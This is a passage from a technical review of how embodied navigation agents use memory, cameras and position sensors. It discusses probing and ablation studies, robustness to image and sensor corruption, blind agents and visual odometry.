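The evidence for memory lapses is mostly behavioural. The researchers watched 300 validation episodes of the six-action agent with perfect labels and sorted the 125 failures into types. In "loop" failures, the agent kept returning to the same places. In "commitment" failures, it approached the goal and then walked past it. Forgetting could explain both types, but the reward could also explain at least the commitment failures. Finding the goal earns 2.5 and entering a new cube earns up to 0.25, so an agent that passes the goal early can collect more by exploring before it comes back, but it fails if it does not return.

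Linear decoders gave some support to the forgetting explanation. They could recover the elapsed time and the largest share of the view that the goal had filled so far, but only imprecisely, and they could barely recover the distance to the goal. The step number alone predicted the time spent in the current cube and the type of room better than any of the GRUs did. The visit-history result of Dwivedi and colleagues still needs a similar check, though a linear decoder may miss what decision trees can find.

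Attempts to fix the supposed lapses failed. Adding an auxiliary task that made the network recall its past actions had no effect on performance. The researchers also altered the part of the hidden state that encoded time, so that the agent would act as if the episode were nearly over and stop at the goal, but this made performance worse. The agent may not use the same direction in the hidden state that was used to decode time, or changing that direction may disturb other information stored in the hidden state.

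### Object-goal agents since 2024

Much stronger agents now work without most of these inputs. In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that receives only colour images and a text description of the target, with no depth, segmentation or position sensor. It processes the images with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of images and kept fixed during navigation training. A transformer replaces the GRU, so the agent can use a separate record of every past step instead of compressing the past into one list of numbers.

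PoliFormer succeeded in 85.5% of the 200 episodes of Chores-S, a benchmark in synthetic houses, where the previous best agent, SPOC, had reached 57.0%. Results vary between runs, and PoliFormer's average over 16 repetitions was 82.5%. In a related set of synthetic houses, replacing an older image network with a small version of DINOv2 raised success from 67.7% to 73.1%. Replacing the agent's memory, a three-layer GRU, with a three-layer transformer raised success from 73.6% to 80.4%.

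Scanned buildings remain harder. *HoloNav-0* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results for two sets of scans. The best are 55.3% on Matterport3D, from the paper's own agent, and 77.2% on the larger HM3D. The results can't be strictly ranked because the agents have different sensors and some results use different versions of HM3D. *GLAM* (2026) measured another agent, BSC-Nav, at 78.5% on half of the HM3D episodes, and warns against comparing scores on that subset with scores on the full benchmark.

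The agents behind these figures take quite different inputs:

- HoloNav-0 uses colour and depth images covering the full circle around it. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, chooses among candidate spots to walk to.
- The agent in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) receives text and colour images from several cameras, including images from earlier steps. It succeeds in 75.6% of HM3D episodes.
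- *ABot-N0* (2026) also describes an agent that uses colour images without depth or position.
- Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation*, use depth and odometry to build an explicit map. Their agent reaches 68.75% on HM3D and 47.3% on Matterport3D without training on the target categories.

A position estimate becomes valuable in object search once the agent has recognised the target. The agent can then mark the target's coordinates on the map and use a ready-made point-goal network to walk to them. Because recognition turns the object-goal task into a point-goal task in this way, a mistaken recognition sends the agent to the wrong place. Lan and colleagues therefore have a vision-language model check each detection before it goes on the map.

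### What perfect detection adds

Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of PoliFormer that receives a perfect bounding box around the target whenever it is in view. This raised success on Chores-S from 85.5% to 95.5%. The same help raised SPOC's success more, from 57.0% to 85.0%, which suggests that much of the gap between the two agents came from how well they recognised the target.

A larger test, with 2,000 episodes at each level of difficulty, shows how PoliFormer's gain depends on distance:

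| Shortest route to the target | Images and text | Images, text and perfect boxes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 m | 89.0% | 98.1% | 9.1 |
| More than 3 m | 82.6% | 90.4% | 7.8 |
| More than 10 m | 72.3% | 86.0% | 13.7 |

When the target is within 3 m, the agent hardly has to search, so the 9-point gain there is a fair estimate of how much imperfect recognition hurts performance. Zeng and colleagues suggest that weaker exploration explains the larger gain over long distances. Recognition could also explain it, since an agent that passes through more rooms sees more objects it could mistake for the target. Even with perfect boxes, the agent fails in 14% of the long episodes, and those failures must come from searching, remembering or getting through the building.

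A check at the end of the episode helps much less. When HoloNav-0 proposes to stop, a separate detector can look for the target and veto the decision. On HM3D, with target categories absent from training, this check raised success from 55.0% to 56.6%. Replacing the detector with GPT-6 Astra, a much more powerful general model, added another 1.8 points. Such a check can only prevent a wrong stop, so it cannot help an agent that walked past the target without noticing it.

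### When familiar things look different

Giving agents perfect boxes shows how much better recognition would help them. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) instead made the scene harder to recognise. They trained eight kinds of agent, each in a single synthetic house with the goal object always in the same place. They then changed how the house looked but kept the floor plan, starting points and goal location the same.

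One agent that had learned its vision from scratch saw its success rate fall from 94% to 58% when researchers replaced the goal object with a different-looking one of the same type. New lighting changed the images more but had no effect. Episodes in this study end in success as soon as the agent is within 1.5 m of the visible goal, whether or not it stops, so the agent must have failed to reach the new object, rather than reached it and not recognised it as the place to stop. The goal had not moved, and an agent that knew the route would still have arrived, so this one evidently steered by the appearance of one particular object.

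The agents with ready-made vision, including those with DINOv2, kept success rates of at least 82% after the same change. New surfaces on the walls, floors and ceilings affected the agents more generally, cutting the average success rate across all eight kinds from 94% to 66%. None of these agents had a position sensor, so they may have used the surfaces to work out where they were. An agent that has seen only one bed does not need to learn what beds have in common, so the figures probably overstate the problem for agents such as PoliFormer, which trained in up to 150,000 houses.

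How much poor image quality harms an agent depends on the agent's design. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, found that an agent relying on colour alone lost 31 points in dim, noisy images. An agent that maps its surroundings from depth hardly suffered in low light, but fell from 50% to 0% when the depth readings were noisy.

### What is known about the newer agents' memory

No published study appears to have decoded the internal states of these newer object-goal agents or disabled parts of them to see what they use. The closest recent work concerns other tasks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear decoders to read plans from the memory of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents that forage for food and found internal states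 that support memory and planning. The whole Sokoban board is visible at once, so a plan found in that agent is weak evidence of how an agent copes with rooms it cannot see.

The methods would also need some adapting. The agent in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* receives images from earlier steps again as input, so part of its memory is a set of old images. PoliFormer stores a separate record for every step, so finding an earlier view in those records would be unsurprising. It is harder to determine which records the agent uses when it chooses an action.

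Current knowledge comes from watching the agents. Zeng and colleagues identify limited memory as the main cause of PoliFormer's failures. After more than four rooms, it starts to return to rooms it has already searched. Ye and colleagues described the same behaviour in 2021, labelling it "loop", in an agent with a perfect position sensor. PoliFormer has no such sensor, and nobody has yet tested whether adding one would stop it from going back.

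## A point-goal agent whose memory follows the position sensor

Unlike the object-goal agents, Dwivedi and colleagues' point-goal agents have a position sensor, which changes what a decoder can find in their memory. The researchers studied both kinds of agent in the same single-room scenes, with the same decoders, unit rankings and ablations.

The point-goal agents performed much better than the object-goal agents. The one with the ResNet succeeded in 92.5% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.755, and the one with the small convolutional network succeeded in 87.8%, with an SPL of 0.712. Their average efficiency in successful episodes (SPL divided by success rate) was about 0.82 and 0.81, compared with 0.50 and 0.45 for the object-goal agents.

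How much each kind of agent relies on its camera can't be judged from success rates alone. Using the small network instead of the ResNet lowers success by 4.7 percentage points in this task and by 33.4 points in the object-goal task, which could mean that good vision also matters less here. But the point-goal agents rarely fail, so they have less room to differ. The small network multiplies the failure rate by about 1.6 in both tasks, from 7.5% to 12.2% in the point-goal task and from 54.2% to 87.6% in the object-goal task.

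### What the sensor supplies

The sensor gives the agent the target's current distance and angle at every step. *RobustNav* describes a very similar agent that passes these two numbers through a single linear layer before combining them with the image features. A decoder should therefore be able to recover the distance even from an untrained network.

The reading gives less information about where the agent is. If the goal is 3 m away and 30° to the left, the agent could be anywhere on a circle of radius 3 m around the goal, and it would have to keep track of its turns and steps to know where. A sensor that reports position and heading relative to the starting point doesn't have this ambiguity.

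### Obstacles on every side

In the object-goal agent, decoders recovered free and blocked spots better in front of the agent than behind it, while in the point-goal agents they recovered them in every direction. The decoders could also recover them in every direction from untrained networks, so navigation training cannot explain why the point-goal agents appear to keep a small map of their surroundings.

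The same problem has come up in drug discovery. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) compared a trained network for designing molecules with a random one of the same architecture. Decoders predicted every chemical property tested essentially as well from the random network as from the trained one. The information came from the architecture and from the description of the atoms in the network's input.

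A navigation agent's image and position reading could each reveal free space, so Dwivedi and colleagues tested them separately. They replaced the position reading with random noise to test vision alone, and replaced the image with zeros to test position alone. The networks followed the same fixed paths in both tests. The decoders recovered what lay ahead of the agent when it had only vision, and what lay behind it when it had only position.

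The first result is expected because the camera faces forward. The second is more surprising, because the distance and angle of a goal contain no direct information about furniture. It arises because the agent cannot walk backwards. If its distance to the goal has just changed, it must have stepped forward, so the cell it left is directly behind it. That cell must be free, because the agent was just standing there.

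If the agent is at distance $d$ from the goal, with the goal at an angle $\theta$ from its heading, a forward step of length $s$ takes it to a new distance

$$d' = \sqrt{d^2 + s^2 - 2ds\cos\theta}$$

For an agent 3 m from the goal that moves in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 30°, each kind of movement leaves a different trace in the reading:

| What the agent does | Change in distance | Change in angle |
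|---|---|---|
| Steps straight towards the goal | 25 cm shorter | None |
| Steps at right angles to the goal | 1 cm longer | About 5° |
| Turns on the spot | None | 30° |
| Tries to step forward but is blocked | None | None |

Evidence of a single step is not enough for the decoders in this study, because the nearest spots they had to classify were two grid steps away. Inferring that the spot two steps behind is free requires evidence of two forward steps in a row, and the outermost ring requires six. An untrained recurrent network can supply some of this evidence, because it mixes each new reading with what remains of earlier ones.

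The network may therefore not represent the floor behind the agent at all. It retains traces of recent readings, and the decoder learns during its own training that certain traces correlate with free floor. The fixed paths make this easier because people mostly walk forwards, so the floor behind the agent is usually free except near the start of an episode or after a turn.

The vision-only test disrupts the network more because it uses random noise, which changes at every step and keeps disturbing the hidden state, making other information harder to read. An image of zeros is the same at every step, so it adds only a constant to the network's input. The vision-only test may thus understate what the camera contributes. A fairer comparison would hold each input constant in turn, or replace each with readings from an unrelated episode. The contrast between ahead and behind would probably remain,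 since it follows from where the camera points and how the agent moves, but the scores from these tests are not enough to determine which sensor contributes more.

### What training added

Distance from the starting point became decodable with training. This result is more interesting than the one for obstacles because the sensor reports only the distance to the goal, so the network has to retain something from earlier in the episode to estimate how far the agent has come.

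The simplest method would be to remember the initial distance to the goal and subtract the current one. If the goal was 4 m away at the start and is 3 m away now, an agent that has walked straight towards it is 1 m from the start. But an agent that has gone around a table could be 3 m from the goal and 2.5 m from the start. The exact distance from the start, $r$, is

$$r = \sqrt{d_0^2 + d^2 - 2d_0d\cos\varphi}$$

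where $d_0$ is the initial distance to the goal, $d$ is the current distance, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the starting point and the agent's current position as seen from the goal. The sensor never supplies $\varphi$. The network would have to work it out by adding up its turns and steps, which is a form of path integration. When the agent has walked straight towards the goal, $\varphi$ is zero and the formula reduces to $d_0 - d$.

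In a single room, an agent can often walk almost straight to the target, so subtraction alone might produce a good decoding score. Elapsed time could also help, since agents tend to be farther from the start later in an episode. Episodes with large detours would test this. If the decoded value still followed the true distance after the agent had walked sideways around the goal, the network would be doing more than subtracting or counting steps. Researchers could look for such detours in the recordings that Dwivedi and colleagues released.

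Training did not make visit history or collisions decodable. Unlike the point-goal agent, the object-goal agent gained information about visit history, with the doubts already described, but hardly any about distance from the start. The difference in visit history makes sense because an agent heading for known coordinates has little need to record where it has looked.

The result for collisions is more surprising, because a blocked step produces a distinctive pattern in the sensor's readings. Human paths may again include too few collisions, and storing a collision for long is of little use, since the next reading will show whether the agent has started moving again.

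### Units 311 and 406

Unit 311 is among the units relevant to distance from the start, though it hardly varies. Its variance is 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, a standard deviation of about 0.00007, while a GRU unit can normally take values between −1 and 1. It cannot track a growing distance in any obvious way, so the decoder probably uses it in combination with unit 406, which tracks the distance to the target.

One possible explanation is that unit 311 takes very slightly different values in different episodes, depending on how far away the goal was at the start. The decoder could then combine this initial distance with the current distance from unit 406 to estimate the agent's progress. A separate test would be needed to determine whether unit 311 encodes the initial distance.

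The decoder's thresholds can pick up such tiny differences, separating 0.50001 from 0.50008 as easily as 0.1 from 0.8. The agent's action layer instead multiplies each unit by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 1, a change of 0.00007 in unit 311 would change an action's score by 0.00007, which would almost never affect which action the agent takes. The layer would need a weight in the thousands to make much use of the unit. The same applies to the network's recurrent connections, which also multiply by weights.

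Unit 311 may therefore be useful to the decoder but nearly useless to the agent, which could be an example of the risk with complex decoders that Belinkov describes. An ablation would reveal little either way, because fixing the unit at its average would typically change its value by less than a ten-thousandth and leave the agent practically unchanged.

### Disabling obstacle and distance units

The ablations used the agent with the small convolutional network, which succeeds in 87.8% of episodes when intact. Disabling 50 units (about a tenth of its memory) that ranked highly for reachability had almost no effect, but disabling 50 that ranked highly for distance from the start brought its success rate close to zero.

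The first result differs from that of the object-goal agent, which took longer routes when its reachability units were disabled. It suggests that the point-goal agent doesn't depend on these units to get around furniture. The current image still reaches the other 462 units at every step, so the obstacle information the agent uses may be spread among them. Or the agent may need little of this information if most of the rooms offer a fairly direct route, or if it can bump into something, notice that its position reading hasn't changed, and try another direction. Counting blocked steps before and after the ablation would help show which explanation is right.

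The second result probably shows that the agent mainly needs to know how far it still has to go, rather than how far it has come. Six of the 50 start-distance units also ranked highly for distance to the target, and these six account for most of the damage and matter much more than the other 44. A point-goal agent can choose its next move without knowing where it began, so one would expect the remaining distance to matter more.

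The overlap of six units is weak evidence that the network stores the two distances together. If the list for target distance also had 50 units, two lists drawn at random from 512 would share about five. The evidence that these units are important is the damage caused by disabling the "start-distance" units. The overlap only helps explain why that damage was so large.

A success rate near zero could also overstate what the agent has lost. Fixing a distance-tracking unit at its average value may signal that the goal is still some way off, however close it is. Li and Janson call this kind of false information spoofing. An agent misled in this way might reach the goal but never stop, and every such episode would count as a failure.

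Stopping is normally easy for point-goal agents. When *RobustNav* ended episodes automatically as soon as the goal was in range, only the object-goal agents improved significantly. The same aid could be tested on the point-goal agent with its six units disabled. If success recovered, the agent would have lost mainly its cue to stop, whereas success still near zero would mean it could also no longer find its way to the goal.

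### How far the agent relies on vision

Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that their point-goal agents show "less reliance on visual information" than the object-goal agents. Several results support this. The trained networks held little more information about obstacles than the untrained ones, and disabling the units that best predicted obstacles barely hurt performance. But disabling a few units that track a quantity the position sensor supplies made the agent fail almost completely.

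These results are evidence that much of what decoders find in the memory comes from the position sensor, and that the agent depends heavily on some of it. They are weaker evidence about the camera's role. In the position-only test, the network received blank images while it was moved along the fixed paths, so its choices had no effect on where it went. A decoder could still identify the floor behind the agent as free, but the test did not measure whether the network would have avoided obstacles.

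An agent can also depend on vision without storing much of what it sees. If a chair appears in front of it, it can turn away immediately and keep no lasting record of the chair. Decoders would then recover little lasting information about obstacles, yet the agent would still have difficulty navigating if someone covered the camera. The ablation of reachability units does not rule this out, because the camera kept working throughout.

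Behavioural tests suggest that at least some point-goal agents depend on vision. In *RobustNav*, simulated dirt on the lens cut a colour-only agent's success rate from 98.8% to 33.6%, even though its position sensor still worked. An agent that also had clean depth images was hardly affected. In *SpikingNav*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the colour-only agent and found that a network with a different image encoder and memory coped substantially better with several kinds of image damage. How much poor images reduce an agent's performance therefore depends on its design as well as its task.

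The ablation evidence also comes from the agent with the weaker image network. That agent may have learned to rely on the sensor because its vision was poor, and the ResNet agent might use obstacle information more. Repeating the ablations on the ResNet agent would test this.

The comparison with object-goal agents is also difficult because they have no position sensor. A point-goal agent given the goal's coordinates only at the start would also need its camera to judge how far it had moved, so the point-goal agent's lower reliance on vision may be mostly an effect of the sensor. A useful test would be to give an object-goal agent a position sensor. If its memory also filled up with distances and recent movements, the sensor would be the likely cause.

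Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that point-goal agents may do well in rooms they have never seen because they rely less on vision. This is plausible, since a new kitchen can look quite different from those in training, but "3 m away, 30° to the left" means the same thing in every room. An agent that bases most of its decisions on such readings has less to relearn.

But an agent that relies heavily on vision could also perform well in new rooms. Free floor looks much the same in many rooms, so an agent could learn to recognise it once and use that skill everywhere. The object-goal agent has a harder visual problem because it must recognise new examples of a whole category, and it must also search for its target. Its lower success rate may reflect these difficulties rather than a greater reliance on vision.

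Srivastava and colleagues' method of changing a house's appearance while keeping its layout could help test the suggestion. If a point-goal agent with a working position sensor kept its success rate when the walls, floors and furniture looked different, that might be because it makes little use of vision. To check this, researchers would also have to blank out the images and let the agent choose its own path. If the agent then failed, it would be relying on vision in a way that carries over to rooms that look different.

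## What happens when the camera or the position sensor is corrupted or removed

Dwivedi and colleagues tested agents on fixed paths, so they did not measure how well an agent finds its own way without a sensor. Other researchers have measured reliance on a sensor through the agent's behaviour. Some trained agents without the sensor, some corrupted it in agents that had already learned to use it, and some replaced it with a less accurate substitute.

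### Training with and without a camera

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans and colleagues trained point-goal agents for up to 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years of experience at one step per second. All the agents in this table had a perfect position sensor. The last column is SPL divided by the success rate.

| Camera | Success rate | SPL | Efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 0.729 | 0.75 |
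| Colour | 99.1% | 0.929 | 0.94 |
| Depth | 99.7% | 0.969 | 0.97 |

Going without a camera reduces an agent's path efficiency much more than its success rate. The blind agent's success rate is only 2.4 percentage points below the depth agent's, but its SPL is 0.24 lower. An efficiency of 0.75 means walking roughly 13 m when 10 m would have been enough. The blind agent must also have learned to get around obstacles, because a fixed rule of heading toward the goal succeeds in only 23% of episodes.

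Success probably holds up because the position sensor always gives the agent the direction of the goal and indicates when it has arrived. Unlike an agent with a camera, a blind agent has to enter a room to find out that it is a dead end, but it can still recover. The simulator also made navigation easier. Partsey and colleagues point out that agents in this version of the task could slide along a wall after walking into it, which probably helps a blind agent more than one that can see the wall coming.

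Most of the routes were short, between 2 and 12 m. On routes of 20 to 25 m, the blind agent's SPL was about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the depth agent. Wijmans and colleagues returned to blind agents in 2023 to study how they reach their goals.

Agents with depth images nearly solved the task. One failed in about 1 of every 1,000 validation episodes, and another, the depth agent in the table, came within about 3% of a perfect SPL.

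Besides having a different camera, the depth agent in the table had a larger image network and memory than the colour agent. Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, made a more even comparison by giving every agent 75 million steps of training and the same kind of image network. Success was 81.8% with colour, 93.0% with depth and 88.6% with both. The agent with both could have matched the depth agent by ignoring its colour images, but it had not learned to do so. The colour agent did worse than the blind agent in the table, presumably because the blind agent trained for much longer. Comparing separately trained agents therefore measures both how much information their sensors provide and how well each agent learned to use them.

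Training without the position sensor had a much larger effect. A colour agent without it had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. The blind agent's SPL of 0.729 suggests that a point-goal agent can manage without a camera more easily than without a position sensor. But an agent that stops slightly too far from the goal scores 0 for that episode, and agents without the sensor often fail this way.

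### Corrupting the images of trained agents

*RobustNav* tests agents that trained with clear images and nearly normal movement. It applies seven visual corruptions: dim light, motion blur, a cracked lens, an out-of-focus image, grainy noise, a field of view cut from 79° to 39.5°, and dirt or water on the lens. These affect the colour image but not the depth image. The movement corruptions make steps and turns too long or too short, push the agent sideways as it walks, or stop it from turning in one direction.

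The table gives success rates in the 15 test apartments, with the adjustable visual corruptions at their most severe:

| Condition | Point-goal, colour | Point-goal, colour and depth | Object-goal, colour | Object-goal, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Dim light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
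| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Grainy noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Narrow view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Dirty lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Sideways drift | 95.7% | 93.4% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Cannot turn one way | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

Averaged over the seven visual corruptions, success with colour alone falls from 98.8% to 70.2% for the point-goal agent and from 31.1% to 8.5% for the object-goal agent. The point-goal agent loses more percentage points (29 against 23), but the object-goal agent loses a larger share of its original success rate (73% against 29%), and this holds for each of the seven corruptions.

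The tasks differ most in dim light and motion blur, which barely affect the point-goal agent but cut the object-goal agent's success rate by about two-thirds. A dark or smeared image may still show where the floor is clear, while finding a mug or an alarm clock takes more detail. The out-of-focus condition fits this explanation, because it cuts a standard image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 9.4%, yet the point-goal agent still succeeds in three-quarters of its episodes.

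The position sensor can explain part of the difference, because only the point-goal agents have one. They can use it to locate the goal and decide when to stop, however bad the image is, while object-goal agents have to do both by sight. When the researchers ended episodes automatically once the target was in range, object-goal success rose by 7.1 points with clear images. With blurred images and sideways drift, it rose by 13.9 points from a base of 4.6%. In those conditions, the agent evidently came within range of many targets without stopping.

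Recognizing the target also seems to matter. With clean depth images, both kinds of agent can still see obstacles. This was almost enough for the point-goal agent, which averaged 97.2% under the visual corruptions, but the object-goal agent still fell from 35.6% to 19.3%. Giving the object-goal agent a position sensor would probably close only part of the gap, because the sensor can't identify the target.

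The object-goal agents also trained for longer, 300 million steps compared with 75 million for the point-goal agents. Extra training on clear images might make an agent more robust, or more dependent on details that a corruption removes. The object-goal agents can also tilt their cameras. A fairer test would train each kind of agent with and without a position sensor, all for the same number of steps, and then corrupt the images of all four.

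Most of the movement corruptions had little effect. The position sensor still reported the agent's true position, so a point-goal agent could correct for a step that went wrong. The exception was losing the ability to turn in one direction, after which only a fifth of point-goal episodes succeeded. An agent that can only turn right can still face any direction, since eleven 30° turns to the right have the same result as one to the left. It had up to 300 actions, but it had never needed to turn this way in training and apparently did not discover that it could.

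### Removing a sensor before or after training

An agent with a colour camera succeeds in 33.6% of episodes when there is dirt on the lens, while an agent that never had a camera succeeds in 97.3%. The size of the gap means little because the simulators and amounts of training differed. Still, such a large disadvantage for the agent with the dirty camera suggests that the two tests don't both measure how much an agent needs to see.

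Training an agent without a sensor tests whether the task requires it, while corrupting the sensor after training shows how much a particular network depends on it. The blind agent had all of training to learn to navigate without sight. The colour agent learned to rely on its images because they were always accurate, so it may treat a smear on the lens as an obstacle and steer around it, which would be a case of spoofing.

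*RobustNav* includes some evidence that the agent's reaction to unfamiliar images was the main problem. The researchers gave the colour agent about 166,000 further steps of training with a dirty lens, roughly 0.2% of its original training. Its success rate rose from 33.6% to 91.8%. The agent may have learned to see past the dirt, or to pay less attention to the camera and more to the position sensor. The extra training took place in the test apartments, so some of the gain may also come from familiarity with them. In any case, the sensors still provided enough information for the task.

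Poor results are hard to interpret in both kinds of test. An agent trained without a sensor may do badly only because it needed more training, as the colour agent's slow rise from an SPL of 0 to 0.15 suggests, and an agent that loses a sensor after training may do badly only because its input is unfamiliar. Success is easier to interpret, since it shows that the task does not require the sensor if the agent trained without it, or that the agent was not depending on the sensor if it was removed after training.

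For the position sensor, researchers can also replace the readings with less accurate ones in the same format. The network then still receives the kind of input it was trained on, so any change in performance is mostly due to the less accurate position information.

### Estimating position from images

The usual substitute is visual odometry, in which a separate network estimates each movement and turn from the way the view shifts between two successive camera images. The agent receives the goal's coordinates once, at the start. After each action, the system uses the estimate to recalculate where the goal lies from the agent's new position:

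$$\hat{g}_{t+1} = R(-\hat{\theta}_t)\,(\hat{g}_t - \hat{m}_t)$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the estimated position of the goal relative to the agent, $\hat{m}_t$ is the estimated movement, $\hat{\theta}_t$ is the estimated turn, and $R(-\hat{\theta}_t)$ rotates the result by the same angle as the turn, in the opposite direction. If the goal is 3 m straight ahead and the agent steps forward 0.25 m, the goal is 2.75 m ahead. If the agent then turns 30° to the left, the goal is still 2.75 m away but 30° to the right.

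Each estimate builds on the one before, so errors persist. If the odometry network's estimate of the first turn is off by 2° and the agent then walks 10 m, its estimated position will be off by about 35 cm. In the later challenges, an agent had to stop within 36 cm of the goal, so this error alone would use up nearly all of the permitted distance.

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, compared visual odometry with dead reckoning, which assumes that every action has its intended effect. In a simulator with exact movements, dead reckoning goes wrong only when the agent bumps into something. The agent still succeeded in only 31.1% of episodes, because it could not correct its position estimate after a collision. Success rose to 53.5% with visual odometry and 94.8% with the true position. With noisy movements,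 the best agent using visual odometry succeeded in only 6.0% of episodes, compared with 92.4% for an agent given the true position.

Better odometry improved these results greatly. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate odometry network for each action, because a step forward and a turn change the view in different ways. They also used the fact that swapping the two images should reverse the estimated movement. They gave these estimates to a navigation network in place of the true position it had trained with. It succeeded in 69.8% of test episodes in the 2020 Habitat challenge, which had noisy images and movements and no position sensor. Training the navigation network a little further raised this to 71.7%.

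Partsey and colleagues raised success on their validation episodes from 64% to 96%, and reached 94% in the 2021 challenge. They gave the odometry network the action the agent had taken as an input, averaged its estimates over mirrored and swapped versions of the images, enlarged the network, and increased its training data from 500,000 image pairs to 5 million. The navigation network stayed the same throughout, so the whole gain came from more accurate position estimates.

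These agents use the camera to estimate their position as well as to see obstacles, so their sense of self-motion also depends on vision. The two uses favour different images. Partsey and colleagues gave their navigation network depth images without colour, since depth is usually best for avoiding obstacles. Zhao and colleagues found that colour helped with odometry. A simple version of their system succeeded in 52% of episodes with colour alone, 54% with depth alone and 61% with both. They suggest that colour makes it easier to match features between successive images.

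*RobustNav* reports a related result for Occupancy Anticipation, an agent with a built-in map that won the point-goal track of the 2020 challenge. When the agent had clean depth images and its true position, dirt on the colour camera's lens did not reduce its success rate, which went from 92.5% to 94.8%. Under the challenge's conditions, where the depth images were noisy and the agent had to estimate its own movement, the same dirt cut success from 65.9% to 41.6%. This fits the idea that colour matters more when the agent has to work out its position from the camera, though the agent may also have needed colour to see obstacles because the depth images were noisy.

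Because Partsey and colleagues use separate networks for odometry and navigation, researchers can test the two uses of vision separately. Given noisy depth images and its true position, their agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes, so image noise alone hardly affects its ability to get around obstacles. Researchers could also blank the images sent to the navigation network while leaving the odometry network's images unchanged. Any drop in success would show how much the agent needs vision for anything other than estimating its position.

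### What a poor position estimate costs

An agent with a poor position estimate often gets close to the goal and stops in the wrong place. Success rate and SPL count this as complete failure. Datta and colleagues therefore introduced SoftSPL, which replaces success with the share of the distance covered:

$$\text{SoftSPL} = \text{average of } \left(1 - \frac{d_T}{d_0}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{L}{P}\right)$$

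where $d_0$ is the walkable distance to the goal at the start, $d_T$ is the distance left when the agent stops, and $L$ and $P$ are the same path lengths as in SPL. An agent that starts 10 m away, takes the shortest route and stops 1 m short scores 0 on SPL and 0.9 on SoftSPL.

| Study | Position information | Success rate | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, exact movements | None after the start | 9.9% | 0.726 |
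| | Dead reckoning | 31.1% | 0.797 |
| | Visual odometry | 53.5% | 0.813 |
| | True position | 94.8% | 0.865 |
| Partsey and colleagues, noisy movements | Basic visual odometry | 64.0% | 0.726 |
| | Improved visual odometry | 96.0% | 0.764 |
| | True position | 99.8% | 0.770 |

In both studies, success depends strongly on the quality of the position information, and SoftSPL depends on it much less. An agent with a camera and a poor position estimate takes a fairly direct route but often stops in the wrong place, whereas a blind agent with a perfect position sensor takes a longer route but stops in the right place.

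The agent with no position information after the start ended its episodes 1.57 m from the goal on average. It received the goal's coordinates only relative to the starting point, so its network must have roughly tracked the agent's movement to get that close. The network received depth images and the agent's previous actions, and could have used either or both to do this. This is evidence of rough path integration inside the network. The evidence would be stronger for long routes with many turns, since counting steps may be enough on a short, fairly straight route.

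Datta and colleagues also tried to strengthen this internal estimate by giving the same kind of agent an extra training task, predicting the goal's current position from its hidden state. Success rose from 9.9% to 19.2%, still far below the 53.5% reached when a separate network estimated the agent's movements and the system added them up.

Visual odometry also transfers poorly to new kinds of building. Partsey and colleagues trained their agent in one set of scanned buildings, Gibson, and tested it in another, Matterport3D. Success fell from 99.8% to 94.4% when the agent was given its true position, and from 96.0% to 79.4% when it used visual odometry. When they ran the system on a real robot without adaptation, it covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but succeeded in only one of nine trials. It avoided obstacles well and had most trouble stopping close enough to the goal.

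Partsey and colleagues see their results as evidence that an agent can navigate without an explicit map. They leave open whether it needs one to track its position over long distances. Odometry only adds up movements, so it cannot detect drift. An agent that recognised a place on a map could correct its position estimate.

### Position estimates since 2025

Point-goal navigation with the true position is now a standard component of larger systems. The object-search system in *Memory Over Maps* (2026) uses a ready-made *DD-PPO* agent with a depth camera and checks whether the agent has arrived. If the agent tries to stop when less than 5% of the object's points in view are confirmed as visible, the system makes it step forward instead.

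Drift remains a problem when the agent is not given its true position. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes the noise-free task as saturated and the noisy one as still difficult. *AnyImageNav* (2026), in which a robot has to find the place shown in a photograph, tried replacing the depth and odometry sensors with several recent networks that reconstruct a camera's path from colour images alone. All of them drifted over a normal episode.

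Developers have tried different ways to handle these errors. *DevGRU* (2026) describes a robot that follows a chain of intermediate goals and predicts corrected coordinates for them, so that errors do not build up over the whole route. The agent in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) receives a colour image and a noisy distance and direction to the goal. If its training data contain the same noise, checking that reading against the image is useful during training, as it would not be with a perfect sensor.

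*LoGoPlanner* (2025) drops the separate odometry module. Its network receives the history of colour and depth images, estimates the agent's position from them internally, and plans a path to the goal. This makes it harder to measure how much the agent relies on its position estimate, because researchers can no longer swap in the true position without changing anything else. They would have to use a decoder to find the estimate inside the network, then alter it and see whether the agent's path changes.

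## How an agent without a camera reaches its goal

An agent without a camera can learn about a building only by moving through it. The blind agents in *DD-PPO* reached their goals in 97.3% of episodes, and Wijmans and colleagues trained new blind agents for their 2023 study to find out how such agents get past furniture they can't see.

### The agent's inputs and memory

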